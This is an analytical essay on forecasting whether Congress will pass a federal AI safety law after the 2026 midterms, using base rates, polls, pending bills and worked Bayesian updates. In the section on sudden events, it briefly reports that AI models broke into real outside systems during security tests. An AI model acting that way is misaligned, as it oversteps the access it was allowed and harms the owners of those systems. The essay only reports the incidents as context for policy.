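Newton's account is slightly too bleak. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images, including AI fakes, posted without the subject's consent. The law was narrow, faced almost no organized opposition and had the first lady's support. A forecaster could conclude that Congress regulates technology when the harm is specific and the cost to companies is low, but that broad regulation of an entire industry is much rarer.

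Base rates can mislead when the present differs from the past in relevant ways. Most of the 98 lobbying issues never became campaign themes, and most had no equivalent of a president already reviewing products before companies released them. But a forecaster should keep the base rate and name each such difference, because a subject that seems unprecedented usually has predecessors that also seemed unprecedented.

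### Public opinion

Americans have become more concerned about AI. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 50 percent in 2025. Gallup found in 2025 that 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Polls taken around the midterms also found broad support for regulation, though voters still ranked AI well below prices and health care. A poll for Transformer's series on the next presidential race found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown.

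A question about wanting "more" regulation does not measure how much regulation people want. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien proposed in 1995 that the public behaves like a thermostat. In symbols,

R = P* − P

where P* is the level of policy people want, P is the level they have and R is the answer they give when a pollster asks whether they want more or less. Suppose that on a scale of 0 to 10, people want AI regulation at level 6 and federal law is at level 1. The gap is 5, and most people will ask for more. If Congress then passes a law that raises the level to 5, the gap shrinks to 1 and support for "more regulation" collapses, although nobody has changed their mind.

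Demand for AI rules can therefore grow for several reasons. People may want more protection than they used to. The government may have moved away from what people want, for example by attacking state AI laws. Or the technology may have become more powerful while the law stayed the same, so the old rules protect people less. In each case demand should fall after a law passes, so a forecaster who extrapolates today's trend to 2030 will probably be wrong.

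In *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), Stuart Soroka and Wlezien tested the model on government spending in the United States, Britain and Canada. Spending tended to follow the public's demands, and the public then asked for less. The connection was stronger in the areas voters cared about most. Polls on AI therefore have some predictive value, but less than they would if AI ranked near the top of voters' concerns.

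Majority support in polls also doesn't guarantee that a policy will be adopted. In their 2012 paper *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated public support for 39 policies in every state, on subjects from abortion to education. States with higher support for a policy were much more likely to have it, but state policy matched the majority view only about half the time. Both can be true if, for example, states adopt a policy only when 70 percent of residents want it. Opinion would then predict very well which states have the policy, but many states with majority support would still lack it.

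For national policy, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reported in 2014 on almost 1,800 proposed changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. The government made the change within four years about 30 percent of the time when the public was about evenly divided, and about 43 percent of the time when 80 percent were in favor. Converted to 18 months as before, the rates are about 13 and 19 percent, so moving from a divided public to 80 percent support adds about 6 points.

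A forecaster should not add those 6 points again whenever a new poll finds that most Americans want AI regulation, because the 20 percent prior already accounts for that support. A new poll matters only if its results differ from earlier ones, and the most useful change would be a rise in the share of voters who call AI their main concern.

### State laws and pending bills

The laws already in force show which rules legislators and companies tolerate. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act contains similar duties. A federal statute that copied these two laws would satisfy the sample question and cost the companies little, because they already have to comply with the state laws.

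State laws can also push an industry to ask for a federal one. In the 1960s, American carmakers resisted federal emission standards until California and other states began to write their own. The companies then supported a national law, partly to override the states, and Congress passed one in 1965. AI may not follow the same path, because an industry can also operate under inconsistent state laws for decades. In 2002, California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people when someone has stolen their data. Every state now has such a law, and Congress still has not replaced them with a national rule.

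#### The fight over preemption

The concessions that the industry would have to make to get federal preemption have grown steadily since 2025. That May, the House voted to ban enforcement of state AI laws for ten years while offering almost nothing in return, and the Senate removed the ban. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold funds from them. Only Congress or a court can override a state law, so the order exposes states that pass AI laws to lawsuits and lost funding but leaves the laws in force. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) therefore overstates the order's effect when it describes the states as "neutered".

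By September 2026, Senate negotiators were offering substantial federal safety rules in exchange for overriding state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report, describes a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also have blocked the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could have challenged its decision in court.

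The terms moved further in December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, none of which preempts stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that would evaluate advanced models and could block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the strictest on releases because it would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive.

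This sequence is better evidence about AI policy than any candidate's victory, because it shows what legislators with the power to bargain consider acceptable. Still, the December bills are opening offers, mostly from Democrats, though Maloy is a Republican. A bill that needs votes from four Republican senators may have to restore some preemption. The sponsors will also have to reintroduce their bills, because all pending bills expire when the new Congress meets in January.

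#### Headlines about the Senate talks

The September negotiations show why a forecaster should discount news about pending bills. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the next week. The talks were serious, involving the Republican majority leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. On 15 September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing leaders to hold a vote on their own bill.

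The same day, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three competing proposals, none with a timetable for a vote. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) noted that Trump remained opposed to regulation. A day later, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Congress had essentially run out of time to act before the midterms. By 29 September, they reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

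A forecaster who raised the chance of the statute by 10 percentage points after the first headline and lowered it by 10 after the last would have ended the month with her original estimate. Someone who looked up how often talks like these produce a law would barely have changed their estimate at all. The month still provided some modest evidence, because senior Republicans had been willing to discuss a federal power to block AI models, which few people would have predicted a year earlier.

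Timing had also worked against a deal. Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that in the summer, House Democrats signaled they would strongly oppose a bill known as GAAIA because they did not want to give Republicans a win before the midterms. That motive is gone, but Republicans may now be just as reluctant to give Democrats a win before the 2028 presidential election.

#### Rules without a statute

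The executive branch has begun to do part of what the bills would require. Hashim and colleagues say Schiff's licensing system would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

This could make the statute more likely, since Congress often writes existing practice into law and the president would find it awkward to veto a version of his own policy. It could also reduce the odds, because companies that already face federal review have less reason to ask for certainty, and members who think the problem is under control will work on other issues. The first effect seems somewhat stronger while Democrats run Congress, since they will not want to leave the power to block models entirely in Trump's hands.

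### Sudden events

The indicators above change slowly, but policy can change quickly. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that most policies stay almost the same for long periods and then change in a burst, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. During the stable periods, a small group of officials, companies and experts controls a subject, and the public accepts their description of it. Critics then describe it in a new way and take their case somewhere new, such as a different committee, a court or a state government. This attracts more critics, and the group's control collapses.

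Their best-known case is civilian nuclear power. Its reputation as clean, cheap progress had been declining since the late 1960s, and utilities stopped ordering new reactors in 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island. Most of the change had already happened before the accident that people remember as its cause.

For AI, the obvious candidates for such an event are the security incidents of 2026. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, which it described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Gold's article about momentum in the Senate appeared the day after the last disclosure, and Solender's headline referred to an "AI panic". The panic started a negotiation but was not enough to finish it before the November election, almost eight weeks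 after Gold's article.

Earlier crises suggest that an event produces a law mainly when somebody has already written the bill. Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to regulate drugs was struggling in 1962 when newspapers reported that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in Europe. Congress passed a stronger version within three months. In June 2002, a Senate committee had just approved an accounting bill when the telecom company WorldCom admitted to a multibillion-dollar fraud, and the Sarbanes–Oxley Act became law five weeks later. After hackers stole the records of about 147 million Americans from the credit bureau Equifax in 2017, Congress held hearings but had no general data-security bill ready to pass, and none became law.

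By this standard, Congress will be more ready in 2027 than it was in September 2026, when negotiators had published no text. Congress will have three detailed bills and a majority that wants to act when the next serious incident happens. A forecaster should therefore expect that incident to affect legislation more than the last ones did.

She can build that expectation into her forecast now. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance of another serious AI incident in 2027, and the statute has a 30 percent chance of passing if one happens and a 15 percent chance if not. Her forecast today is 0.40 × 30 + 0.60 × 15 = 21 percent. If an incident happens, she should move to 30 percent, and as quiet months go by she should move gradually toward 15. People who follow AI already expect some incidents, so if she treats them as complete surprises, she will update too much after an incident and too little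 after quiet months.

### What forecasters concluded from the midterms

Within five weeks of the election, several writers published forecasts of what the new Congress would do about AI. They agreed on nearly all the facts above but based their forecasts on different ones.

| Forecast | What it expects | Indicator it relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Shakeel Hashim, Transformer | A strong law on advanced models in the first months of 2027, which Trump might sign | Party control |
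| Juan Londoño, Cato Institute | Light rules at most, because of the veto | The president as a veto point |
| Lawfare | States keep their separate laws, with a federal standard possible | Existing state law, then party control |
| Casey Newton, Platformer | Failure unless Democrats settle on a goal | The record on social media |

The first and boldest forecast was Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), published the morning after the vote. Hashim expected a stronger bill than the original FRONTIER Act, one that would set demanding safety standards, make developers test their most powerful models and get approval for them, and override fewer state laws. He conceded that AI had not decided people's votes, so his argument doesn't depend on reading the election as a referendum on AI. It rests on the four Republicans needed in the Senate, Republicans' willingness to defy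 Trump after a heavy defeat, and members' reduced fear of industry super PACs.

The first of these is arithmetic, and the last is the weakest. The national swing explains much of both the industry's losses and the safety groups' victories. Hashim's optimism about the president is mostly conjecture. He suggests that Trump, who hates losing, may blame the advisers who led him to a loss, and that the companies will tone down their opposition. Either could happen, but a forecaster can't look them up. To his credit, Hashim names a date and the contents of the law, which makes his forecast much easier to check than the others.

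Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill must survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation, and that this creates an opening for modest rules. The forecast matches what Cato would like to happen, which is a reason for caution but does not make the reasoning about the veto wrong. Londono also assumes that the administration's preference is stable. This is the forecast's weak point, because by December the White House was ordering developers to hire auditors.

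The forecast in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, is less definite. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the midterms won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe. The prediction that the patchwork will continue is the safest anyone made, because it only requires Congress to keep doing what it has done since 2025. The article also cites the $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology shares in the days after the election as evidence.

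The sell-off is weak evidence about safety duties. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported that investors were also worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. The part that reflected the election was probably about construction. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American data center capacity. Such bans could greatly reduce a company's value even if Congress imposed no duties on its models.

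Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, is the only one to start from a precedent. He thinks Democrats won a strong mandate against data centers, billionaires and the AI industry's promises, but have not agreed on what they support. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarizes the rest of his argument. Democrats need a fallback plan because they lack a majority that can overcome a filibuster or a veto, and the industry will probably push for preemption. He also argues that the local groups fighting data centers, the parents of children harmed by chatbots and the safety super PACs rarely speak to each other.

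This comparison explains how a popular cause can fail even when majorities in both parties support it. But it is imperfect, because social media companies never had to submit their products to the government before releasing them, and AI developers now do. There is also more agreement about the remedy for AI than Newton allows, since the three main bills share a regulator, an evaluation system and a power to block models.

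Some people who predict AI policy are also trying to make their predictions come true. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) interprets the midterm results as support for regulating AI and urges Democrats to act before the next presidential election. She sponsors the FRONTIER Act, so she benefits if colleagues accept this interpretation. Her article is good evidence that the bill will return in January, but poor evidence of why people voted as they did.

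Scholars of Congress who were not writing about AI were more cautious than Hashim. Casey Burgat of George Washington University told Stevenson that the new majority's most immediate effect would be investigations, because he saw little room for bipartisan lawmaking. Binder expected budget bills, which can avoid a filibuster, to serve more as messages than as laws while Trump can veto them. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute thought coalitions large enough to override a veto were no longer inconceivable, particularly on bills that return power from the president to Congress. An AI law could be that kind of bill, since the administration currently decides which models to hold back.

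The forecasts conflict less on the sample question than they seem to. Londoño's light-touch law would count if it required developers to report accidents and penalized those who didn't, so the answer could be yes even if Hashim is wrong about how strong the law would be. The main conflict is over whether Trump would sign a moderate bill. Democrats can pass one in the House without Republican votes and need four Republicans in the Senate, but overriding a veto would take about 40 Republicans across the two houses. A forecaster with one hour for the question in December 2026 should use it to read what the White House has said about the three bills.

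## Two updates worked through in numbers

Earlier sections estimated what an election reveals, what the winner changes and how other politicians react. Adding those estimates gives the full update for the New York primary and for the November midterms. The poll results, market prices and vote counts below are real, but every probability of a law passing is illustrative.

### The New York primary

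Earlier examples gave the sample statute a 20 percent chance. This calculation starts at 30 percent, near the top of what the record supports, to represent a more optimistic forecaster. Metaculus forecasters gave a 35 percent chance that the federal government would mandate safety checks for AI models (*Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29*, 2025). But their deadline was January 2029, and a regulation or executive order would also have counted. The law firm Steptoe (2026), which tracks selected federal AI bills, listed only one as enacted by August, the Take It Down Act.

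Alex Bores also had about a 30 percent chance of winning, but that figure is unrelated to the 30 percent forecast that the statute passes. His defeat revealed very little about voters. Suppose he would have won in 30.7 of every 100 futures where the statute passes and 29.7 of every 100 where it fails. The likelihood ratio for a defeat is 69.3 / 70.3, or 0.986, which lowers the odds of passage from 0.429 to 0.423 and the forecast from 30 to 29.7 percent.

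The effects of the seat and of other politicians' reactions are easier to calculate in percentage points. Earlier estimates made the statute 1 point more likely with Bores in Congress than with Micah Lasher, and another 1.5 points more likely if politicians had a Bores victory to react to. A defeat takes away 30 percent of each gap, because that was the chance of a win:

30 − 0.3 − (0.30 × 1) − (0.30 × 1.5) = 28.95 percent

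The forecast therefore falls to about 29 percent, which corresponds to a combined likelihood ratio of 0.95. The same ratio lowers the earlier prior of 20 percent to about 19 percent.

#### What a fall to 20 percent would require

Some forecasters may think the defeat of Bores, the country's best-known AI safety candidate, justifies an update of more than one percentage point. Going from 30 to 20 percent would lower the odds from 0.429 to 0.25. To justify that, his defeat would have to be 1.7 times as likely in futures without the law as in futures with it.

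Given that ratio and a 70 percent chance of losing, Bores would have to lose 80 percent of the time in futures without the law and 47 percent of the time in futures with it. The forecast after a victory would then have to be 53 percent, because 0.30 × 53.3 + 0.70 × 20 = 30. Anyone who dropped to 20 percent when he lost should have been ready to raise the forecast to 53 percent if he had won. Few people would accept that the result of one Manhattan primary could make a 33-point difference to the probability of a federal law.

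#### Changing the assumptions

The main uncertainty is how much the defeat frightened other politicians. In the strong version of this theory, an AI safety bill that becomes a serious prospect is 30 percentage points less likely to pass after a Bores defeat than after a victory. With a 30 percent chance that a bill gets that far, politicians' reactions make passage 9 points less likely overall, instead of 1.5.

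The seat could also matter more. *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* predicted that House Democrats would treat Bores as a leader on AI and that he would influence their priorities even in his first term. The table allows for this by raising the seat's gap from 1 point to 3. It also includes a forecaster who trusted the polls more than the markets and thought the race was even. Gizmodo reported on the day of the primary that the latest polls had Bores and Lasher tied.

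| Assumptions | After a defeat | After a victory | Likelihood ratio of the defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reacts, and both men would be equally useful in Congress | 29.7% | 30.7% | 0.99 |
| Central estimates | 29.0% | 32.5% | 0.95 |
| Bores would have led House Democrats on AI | 28.4% | 33.9% | 0.92 |
| Central estimates, but an even race | 28.3% | 31.8% | 0.92 |
| Strong deterrence | 26.7% | 37.7% | 0.85 |
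| Strong deterrence and an even race | 24.5% | 35.5% | 0.76 |

These forecasts don't account for the margin. A forecaster who had expected a clear defeat could treat the narrow loss as mildly good news about voters, which would bring her back to about 30 percent. A reasonable range after the defeat is therefore 24.5 to 30 percent. Four of the six forecasts in the table are within two points of where she started, and the two with strong deterrence fall by more than that.

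The bottom of the range is hard to defend. According to Gizmodo, Bores wrote in an op-ed that Democratic leaders were already telling candidates in competitive races to avoid talking about AI. If so, much of the fear existed before the vote, and a forecaster should already have included it and should update only on the fear that the defeat added.

Later events also don't look like strong deterrence. One month after the primary, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which proposes audits and transparency reports for developers of advanced models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). They had probably been working on it before June, so its introduction is weak evidence that nobody was afraid, but they did not withdraw it.

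The cryptocurrency precedent is mixed as well. The Clarity Act, the market bill that 78 House Democrats supported after Sherrod Brown's 2024 defeat, had not become law by October 2026. Traders gave it a 5 percent chance, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts the U.S. Clarity Act's odds of passage at just 5%* (2026). Threats may still work better for stopping a bill than for passing one, and opponents of the sample statute only need to stop it.

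### The South Carolina Senate race

The same calculation works for the midterms, a general election. The forecaster again starts at 30 percent on the eve of the vote so that the results are comparable.

The Democrat Annie Andrews was not expected to win South Carolina's Senate seat. Four days before the vote, *Five Senate races that are tightening before midterms* (Rahman, 2026) reported that the prediction market Polymarket gave her a 28 percent chance. The Cook Political Report rated the seat as leaning Republican, and Senator Darline Graham led the polling average by 2.7 points. On election night, Andrews led by about 51 to 47 with 86 percent of the expected vote counted, according to Raw Story's *Stunning upset in deep red South Carolina* (2026). That margin was almost 7 points better for her than the polling average.

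The AI issue probably explains little of the 7-point surprise. Andrews had made data centers so prominent that a forecaster might double her usual estimate of how much AI can move a race, but even then the earlier formula for dividing up a surprise attributes only about 0.4 points to AI.

*In Democrats’ second Senate flip of the night* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Graham ran about 10 points behind the Republican candidate for governor in the same state on the same day. The national swing affected both candidates, so it cannot explain the difference. But Graham also differed from the other candidate in ways unrelated to AI. Trump had picked her to fill the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, and campaigned for her repeatedly. The 10-point gap combines the effects of these differences with those of data centers and the $4.8 million that AI groups spent on her.

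Suppose the gap between an Andrews victory and a defeat is 2 points, made up of 0.3 for what the result reveals about voters, 0.2 for her vote in the Senate and 1.5 for the reaction of other politicians, the same as for Bores. The reaction could be smaller, because industry money had already lost some of its reputation. Stan reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

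With Andrews at 28 percent, her victory would add 2 × 0.72 = 1.4 points. But this would count the national swing twice, because the forecaster also has to update on Democrats winning Congress. That same night, according to Franzen, Democrats won a Kansas Senate seat for the first time since 1932. In a year like that, Andrews was probably more likely to win than to lose. If her chance was 60 percent given the results elsewhere, her victory added only 2 × 0.40 = 0.8 points.

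### Both chambers change hands

#### Why control matters more than a seat

Control of Congress changes the forecast much more because the majority decides which bills get a vote. Splitting a bill's passage into three stages makes the difference easier to estimate. The next table compares a Democratic Senate with a Republican one, assuming that Democrats win the House, which was almost certain.

| Stage | Democrats win both chambers | Republicans keep the Senate |
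|---|---|---|
| Leaders bring a bill with binding duties to a vote in both houses | 85% | 50% |
| The bill survives the filibuster and passes both houses | 65% | 60% |
| The president signs it, or Congress overrides his veto | 60% | 70% |
| All three | 33% | 21% |

The last stage is harder under Democrats because President Trump would like their bill less. The two columns still differ by 12 points, compared with 3.5 for the New York primary and 2 for South Carolina. Most of the 12 points come from the first stage. A single new senator can vote for an AI bill but cannot force the leaders to schedule one.

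#### How much the polls had already said

A forecaster should not have waited until election night to use this table. Her forecast at any time should be

21 + 12 × chance that Democrats win both chambers

Democrats' chances rose through the autumn. Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026) quotes the forecaster Nate Silver recalling that in August he had Democrats as strong favorites to win the House, with the Senate close to a toss-up. In mid-September, prices on Polymarket's *2026 Midterms* page, scaled to add up to 100 percent, implied a 57 percent chance that Democrats would win both. Political Wire's *Forecasters Favor Democrats to Win House and Senate* (2026) reported in early October that Silver had raised their chance of winning the Senate to 71 percent.

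Estimates just before the vote still differed. A model from the election data firm Decision Desk HQ gave Democrats a two-in-three chance of winning both chambers (Cillizza, Skelley and Murrell, 2026, *Democrats now have a 2-in-3 chance*). Two days before the vote, the price on the prediction market Kalshi implied about a 70 percent chance of Democratic control of Congress (EconoTimes, 2026, *Kalshi Puts Democratic Control of Congress at About 70%*). Morris and Marriner (2026) put the chance at 79 percent in *The final polls and race ratings show a late shift toward Democrats*.

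| Date | Chance of winning both chambers | Forecast for the statute |
|---|---|---|
| August | about 50% | 27% |
| Mid-September | 57% | 27.9% |
| Early October | about 71% | 29.5% |
| Eve of the vote, middle of the range | 75% | 30% |
| After Democrats won both chambers | 100% | 33% |

Half of the rise from 27 to 33 percent should therefore have happened before anyone counted a vote, so control of Congress itself justified an update of only 3 points on election night. A forecaster who had trusted Decision Desk HQ would have added 4 points then, and one who had trusted Morris and Marriner would have added 2.5.

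#### The size of the majority

The size of the victory was the surprise. Eight days before the vote, Call the Map's *Senate forecast* (2026) had a median of 51 Democratic seats, with 80 percent of its simulations between 46 and 55. Morris and Marriner converted the ratings of three groups of race analysts into seats and got a median of 52. Morris expected 54 if the polls were as wrong as in the last two midterms. Democrats won 56. They also won about 20 more House seats than any of the three groups' ratings implied.

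Four more Democratic senators mean that a bill needs four fewer Republicans, and a heavy defeat may make more Republicans willing to cooperate. Suppose this raises the chance of passing both houses from 65 to 70 percent. The forecast becomes

0.85 × 0.70 × 0.60 ≈ 36 percent

This increase includes South Carolina's 0.8 points. The 33 percent was an average over Democratic majorities of every size, so a bare majority would have left the forecast slightly lower. The midterms moved the forecast from 30 percent on the eve of the vote to 36 percent, a combined likelihood ratio of about 1.3. The same ratio would raise a 20 percent forecast to between 24 and 25 percent.

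So the midterms justified an update about six times as large as the New York primary did, even though the polls had predicted much of the outcome and hardly anyone based their vote on AI.

#### Limits on the update

The president's intentions matter most in this calculation. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, emphasized that Trump keeps his veto over any federal AI law. Suppose the forecaster thinks a Democratic bill has a 30 percent chance of surviving the final stage and a bill from a divided Congress has a 50 percent chance. Her forecast would then rise from 16 to 18 percent. If she instead put those chances at 85 and 90 percent, it would rise from 42 to 51 percent. Under these assumptions, the midterms raise her forecast by 2 to 9 points.

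Her forecast after an event also cannot exceed her earlier forecast divided by the probability of the event. Democrats had a 75 percent chance of winning both chambers, so control alone could raise a forecast of 30 percent to at most 30 / 0.75 = 40 percent. It would reach 40 percent only if the statute could not become law under any other kind of Congress.

Hashim wrote the morning after the vote that the likelihood of strong AI legislation "just shot up". A forecaster who went from 30 to 60 percent that morning would need a likelihood ratio of 3.5. Control of Congress could not justify a ratio that large, so she would have to argue that a landslide was 3.5 times as likely in futures with the statute as in futures without it, or admit that 30 percent had been too low all along. The second explanation may often be true. It is fine for her to correct an old mistake on election night, but she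 should not attribute the correction to the election.

The direction of the update also depends on the question, so someone who says that the midterms made "AI legislation" more likely has to specify which legislation. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, argued that the results upended Republican plans to preempt state AI and privacy laws. Suppose a statute that only preempted state AI laws had a 30 percent chance if Republicans kept the Senate and a 10 percent chance if they lost it. Its chance would then have fallen from 15 percent on the eve of the vote to 10 percent the next day.

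#### South Carolina as an early signal

On election night, the South Carolina result briefly justified an update much larger than 0.8 points. Broderick (2026), in *Democrat Annie Andrews notches upset win in South Carolina Senate race*, reported the Associated Press's call late that evening, when several other races were still undecided. A party that could win a state Trump had carried by 18 points would probably win a Senate majority too. If the call raised the chance of a Democratic Congress from 75 to 97 percent, it justified adding 12 × 0.22 = 2.6 points at once.

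This update was legitimate, but it was an early part of the larger one. When the remaining races confirmed the majority, they could add only another 0.4 points for control. Forecasters who add 2.6 points for South Carolina and then 3 more for the Senate count the same news twice.

### Which single elections deserve a large update

Four features can make one election matter far more than the New York primary did. An election with none of them rarely justifies moving a forecast by more than a couple of points.

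Andrews's seat was the 56th, so Democrats would have controlled the Senate without her. If the other races had left them with exactly 50 seats and South Carolina undecided, her win would have given them the majority. If her odds of winning had been even, the win would have raised the forecast by half of the 12-point gap, or 6 points.

This happened in January 2021, when Democrats won two Senate runoffs in Georgia on the same day. That gave them 50 seats, and the vice president could break ties. In August 2022 the Senate passed the Inflation Reduction Act, a large package of climate, tax and health measures, by 51 votes to 50, with every Republican opposed. If either Georgia Democrat had lost, the bill would not have passed in that form. Forecasters can also update too much on a pivotal seat. Some gave up on health reform after Scott Brown's victory in 2010, but it passed later that year.

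The winner of a governor's race can act alone, signing or vetoing a bill that hundreds of legislators have debated. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Both houses of California's legislature had passed the bill by wide margins and could have overridden him, but they have not overridden a governor in more than 40 years.

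Suppose a strict AI bill has a 60 percent chance of reaching the governor, and one candidate would sign it 90 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. The chance that the bill is signed then differs between the candidates by 0.60 × 60 = 36 points, so the result of an evenly matched race would move the forecast up or down by 18 points. The election would matter much less for a mild bill that both candidates would probably sign. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals had failed while modest ones that resembled industry practice became law. Elections for governor should therefore matter most for forecasts about strict bills.

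In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after campaigning on an immediate moratorium on new data centers, as Newsroom America reported. She can veto bills that would make data centers easier to build, so the forecast probability of such bills becoming law should fall sharply. But a statewide moratorium written into law would still need the legislature.

**Voters decide the policy itself.** In November 2020, California voters approved Proposition 24, which strengthened the state's privacy law and created an agency to enforce it. A forecaster who had given the measure a 75 percent chance could then raise the forecast to almost 100 percent. The policy was nearly certain if the measure passed and very unlikely if it failed, so the size of the update depended only on how uncertain the vote was. The local data center bans of November 2026 were similar, but they settled the question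 only for the places that voted.

**The result is a large surprise.** An upset moves the forecast by most of the gap between the forecasts under each winner. If that gap is small, even an upset changes the forecast little, so this feature matters mainly in combination with one of the other three.

### The 2024 presidential election

Donald Trump's victory over Kamala Harris in November 2024 is the clearest case for a large update on AI policy. At the time, the main federal policy on AI safety was Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden had signed in October 2023. It required companies to tell the government when they trained models above a very high computing threshold (10²⁶ operations) and to share their safety test results. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents broad powers over industry.

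An executive order directs federal agencies without a new law, so the next president can cancel it with a signature. Trump had promised in December 2023 to cancel this one on his first day, and the Republican platform repeated the promise in July 2024. Harris, as Biden's vice president, had promoted the order and would almost certainly have kept it.

Suppose a forecaster was asked whether the order would still be in force on 1 February 2025. She might have given it 97 percent under Harris and 5 percent under Trump. The main statistical models had the race almost exactly even on the eve of the vote, so her forecast was 51 percent. After Trump won, it fell to 5:

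gap × chance of a Harris victory = 92 × 0.50 = 46 points

Trump's victory was about 20 times as likely in futures where the order did not survive as in futures where it did. A forecaster who trusted the betting markets, which gave Trump about a 60 percent chance of winning, would have started with a 42 percent chance of the order surviving and lowered it by 37 points, to 5 percent. Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025.

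None of this came from learning what voters thought about AI, which hardly featured in the campaign. Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, the three states that decided the election, by about 230,000 votes in total. If fewer than 1 in 100 voters there had switched to Harris, she would have become president and the order would have survived, though public opinion on AI would have been essentially the same.

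The same election justified a much smaller update on legislation. Suppose the forecaster thought Congress had a 12 percent chance of enacting binding safety duties by the end of 2026 under Harris, and 6 percent under Trump. The forecast would have fallen from 9 to 6 percent. Republicans won the Senate that night too, and a President Harris would probably have struggled to get an AI bill through it.

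The large update also applied only to the near term. The revocation ended the federal reporting duty, and three days later Trump signed another order telling agencies to undo actions that conflicted with his policy. But the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, survived under a new name. Seven months after the revocation, forecasters on Metaculus still gave a 35 percent chance that mandatory federal safety checks would be introduced before Trump's term ended. By December 2026 his administration was telling developers to hire outside safety auditors. Someone who concluded from the 2024 result that the federal government would leave AI developers alone until 2029 had updated far too much.

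A president can also quickly use these powers in the opposite direction. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2025) lists two orders from the end of 2025: one that expanded the scientific data and computing power the government provides for AI research, and the order against state AI laws. Forecasts about executive orders should therefore depend heavily on who is president, and forecasts about statutes much less.

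### Typical sizes of update

The table assumes a statute with a starting probability of about 30 percent and, unless noted, a nearly even election. An upset can nearly double these figures, and an expected result can reduce them to almost zero.

| Election | Main channel | Update on a federal AI safety statute | Forecast it can move furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary in a safe seat, favorite wins | Reactions of other politicians | 0 to 2 points, or about 5 with strong deterrence | Who will hold the seat |
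| House race that does not decide the majority | Reactions of other politicians | Under 1 point | How the district's member will vote |
| Senate upset that does not decide the majority | Reactions of other politicians | About 1 point | How the state's senator will vote |
| Race that decides control of a chamber | Which bills get a vote | About 6 points | Bills that only one party's leaders would schedule |
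| Both chambers change hands, as polls predicted | Which bills get a vote, and how many Republicans they need | 2 to 9 points | Preemption without safety duties, about 5 points down |
| Governor | Signature or veto | Under 1 point | A strict state AI bill, 15 to 20 points |
| President | Executive orders, signature or veto | About 3 points | An existing executive order, 40 to 50 points |
| Ballot measure | The vote is the policy | 0 to 1 point | The measure itself, which the vote settles |

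## Checking afterwards whether the updates were too large

Most of the updates in the table above are small, and people exaggerate small updates the most. A forecaster who wrote down her estimates can check later whether she exaggerated her updates.

### How people misjudge the strength of evidence

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) showed 500 people the suit of a card and asked for the percentage chance that it came from each of two decks. A computer had picked the deck, and each was equally likely. One deck had more spades and the other more diamonds, in mirror-image proportions. If spades made up 51 percent of one deck and 49 percent of the other, a spade was very weak evidence, and the right answer was a 51 percent chance that it came from the deck with more spades. If the shares were 95 and 5 percent, the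 right answer was 95 percent. The experiment covered 16 strengths of evidence across roughly this range.

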